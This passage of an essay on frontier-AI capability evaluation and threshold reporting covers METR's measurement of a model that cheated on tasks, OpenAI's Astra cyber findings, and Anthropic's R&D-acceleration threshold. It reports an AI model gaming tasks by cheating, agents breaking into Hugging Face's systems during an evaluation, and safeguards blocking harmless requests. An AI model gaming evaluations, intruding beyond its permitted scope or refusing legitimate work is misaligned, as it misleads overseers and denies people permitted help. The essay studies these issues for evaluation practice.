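| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits Sol with long tasks that it may not be able to do without cheating. Counting them as failures might underrate Sol, since a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it.

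METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Running the same tasks again would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to count cheating, so tasks without exploitable bugs would help more.

METR still concluded that Sol doesn't reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a good way to report a failed measurement, because readers can see that the conclusion doesn't rest on the time horizon. But the argument from the trend works only if the new model hasn't jumped ahead of it, and a jump is one of the main things an outside evaluation should detect.

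### When "not ruled out" counts as dangerous

Safety frameworks tie the safeguards a model needs to its capability level. If a developer treats a model as safe until it is proven dangerous, a weak test is enough to release it. In some cases, developers have therefore assumed that a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people meaningful help with biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026.

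Like the burden of proof in court, this default governs what people should do without settling what they should believe. The label doesn't always make clear whether it reports a decision or a finding. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI described a decision when it wrote that it was "treating" the new models as High in cybersecurity and biology, and a finding when it wrote that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. A month later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described Sol as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold" in cybersecurity. Someone who read only the later wording would take High for a finding.

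That August announcement was about Astra. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September OpenAI said it believed Astra did meet the threshold.

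When OpenAI said "cannot rule out" in August, its evaluations had shown significant advances, but not enough for a verdict. By September it had stronger evidence. Astra had built one chain of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. The verdict still required judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the announcement describes only a few examples.

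The precautions started 25 days before the finding, which matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra wasn't involved, but a default that applies only after testing ends would come too late to prevent such accidents.

### How Anthropic words thresholds it hasn't reached

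Anthropic's biology threshold CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model falls short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and it kept the same biological safeguards. Stating the uncertainty is more informative than a plain "not reached", but it doesn't tell readers what result would have changed the verdict. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card. No report that experts produced with Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short, but wants to know how high the numbers would have to be to change the verdict.

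Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company sees AI double the pace of progress or expects it to. In July Anthropic wrote without any hedge that Claude Opus 5 doesn't cross this threshold, but it later changed its wording.

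| Date in 2026 | About | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | It "does not cross" the threshold |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling due to AI |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | The company as a whole | Threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" |

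Zinner points out that the last two entries are compatible, since the first assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the second rests on the progress that Anthropic expects from later models. But someone who read only the system card on 9 November would have missed a determination that Anthropic disclosed in a financial filing the next day.

The measurements fall close to the threshold of 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz cites 1.88 from Anthropic's system card, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic repeated its calculation 100 times to see how much the result varied, and got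 2 or more in 32 of the runs.

Both intervals include 2, so the measures "do not show" that progress has doubled, but they don't rule it out either. How much of the acceleration AI caused is a separate question. Reporting 1.88 with its interval, next to the threshold of 2, would give readers far more information than calling the result "uncertain".

A report should say what it leaves out, because missing evidence can make it hard for outsiders to settle a disagreement. For example, people who have studied the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that Anthropic's models had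 crossed it by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Outsiders can't easily decide who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The risk can be low even when it is uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold, for instance because the safeguards are adequate. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy since February has put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. That seems sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but "the risk is low" shouldn't replace a statement about what the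 model can do, because safeguards can change after the report comes out.

### What precaution costs

Evaluators can never rule out a capability completely, because even 3,000 failures leave a small success rate open. A rule that treats every capability as present until somebody rules it out would therefore apply to every model. The rule needs a limit, and the comparison of costs used for convictions in court can supply one. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the developer should act when the probability of the capability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose we took Anthropic's 32 out of 100 as a rough probability that progress has doubled. Precaution would then be worthwhile if a missed danger were only a little more than twice as bad as a needless precaution. (The 32% reflects only statistical noise in one index, so this is an illustration.)

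Needless precautions can delay or block useful work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and it warns that the extra checks may stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, would keep blocking some harmless requests. Its successor, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added little protection. A default adopted as a precaution should therefore have a review date, so that it doesn't outlast the uncertainty that justified it.

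The choice of default also affects how thoroughly developers test their models. If an unproven capability counts as absent, a developer can avoid costly safeguards by running weak tests. If it counts as present, the developer has a reason to pay for a thorough search that might show the model lacks it. This is a good argument for counting unproven capabilities as present when the danger is severe. However, a company that already has the safeguards in place can then apply the label "High" and never find out what the model can do.

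### A worked report entry

An entry for an unsettled claim should keep the evidence separate from the decision. The example below uses Hong and colleagues' trial. It assumes a developer is deciding whether to remove biological safeguards from a mid-2025 model, and that missing a danger would be 20 times as bad as keeping needless safeguards. The probability of a doubling comes from fitting a bell curve, on a logarithmic scale, to the trial's published interval for the core tasks.

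| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Access to mid-2025 AI models at least doubles the share of novices who complete the three core laboratory tasks. |
| Evidence for | People with AI did better at 21 of 22 tracked steps. This supports some benefit, but not specifically a doubling. |
| Evidence against | 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without. The combined analysis of all tasks estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), which implies about a 7% chance of a doubling. |
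| Power of the search | 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. |
| Status | Unsettled. The standard was a 90% interval entirely above or entirely below 2, and the interval includes 2. |
| Default adopted, and why | Keep the safeguards, as if the claim were true. With the assumed costs, precaution is worthwhile above about 5%. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1 the limit would be about 9%, and the decision would change. |
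| What would settle it | A trial with roughly 360 people per group would probably rule out a doubling if AI makes no difference. If the true ratio is close to 2, even a much larger trial might not settle the claim. Newer models need their own trial. |

A one-line summary should still give the status and the reason for it: "A trial with 153 novices was too small to show whether AI doubles their success rate, so the question is unsettled."
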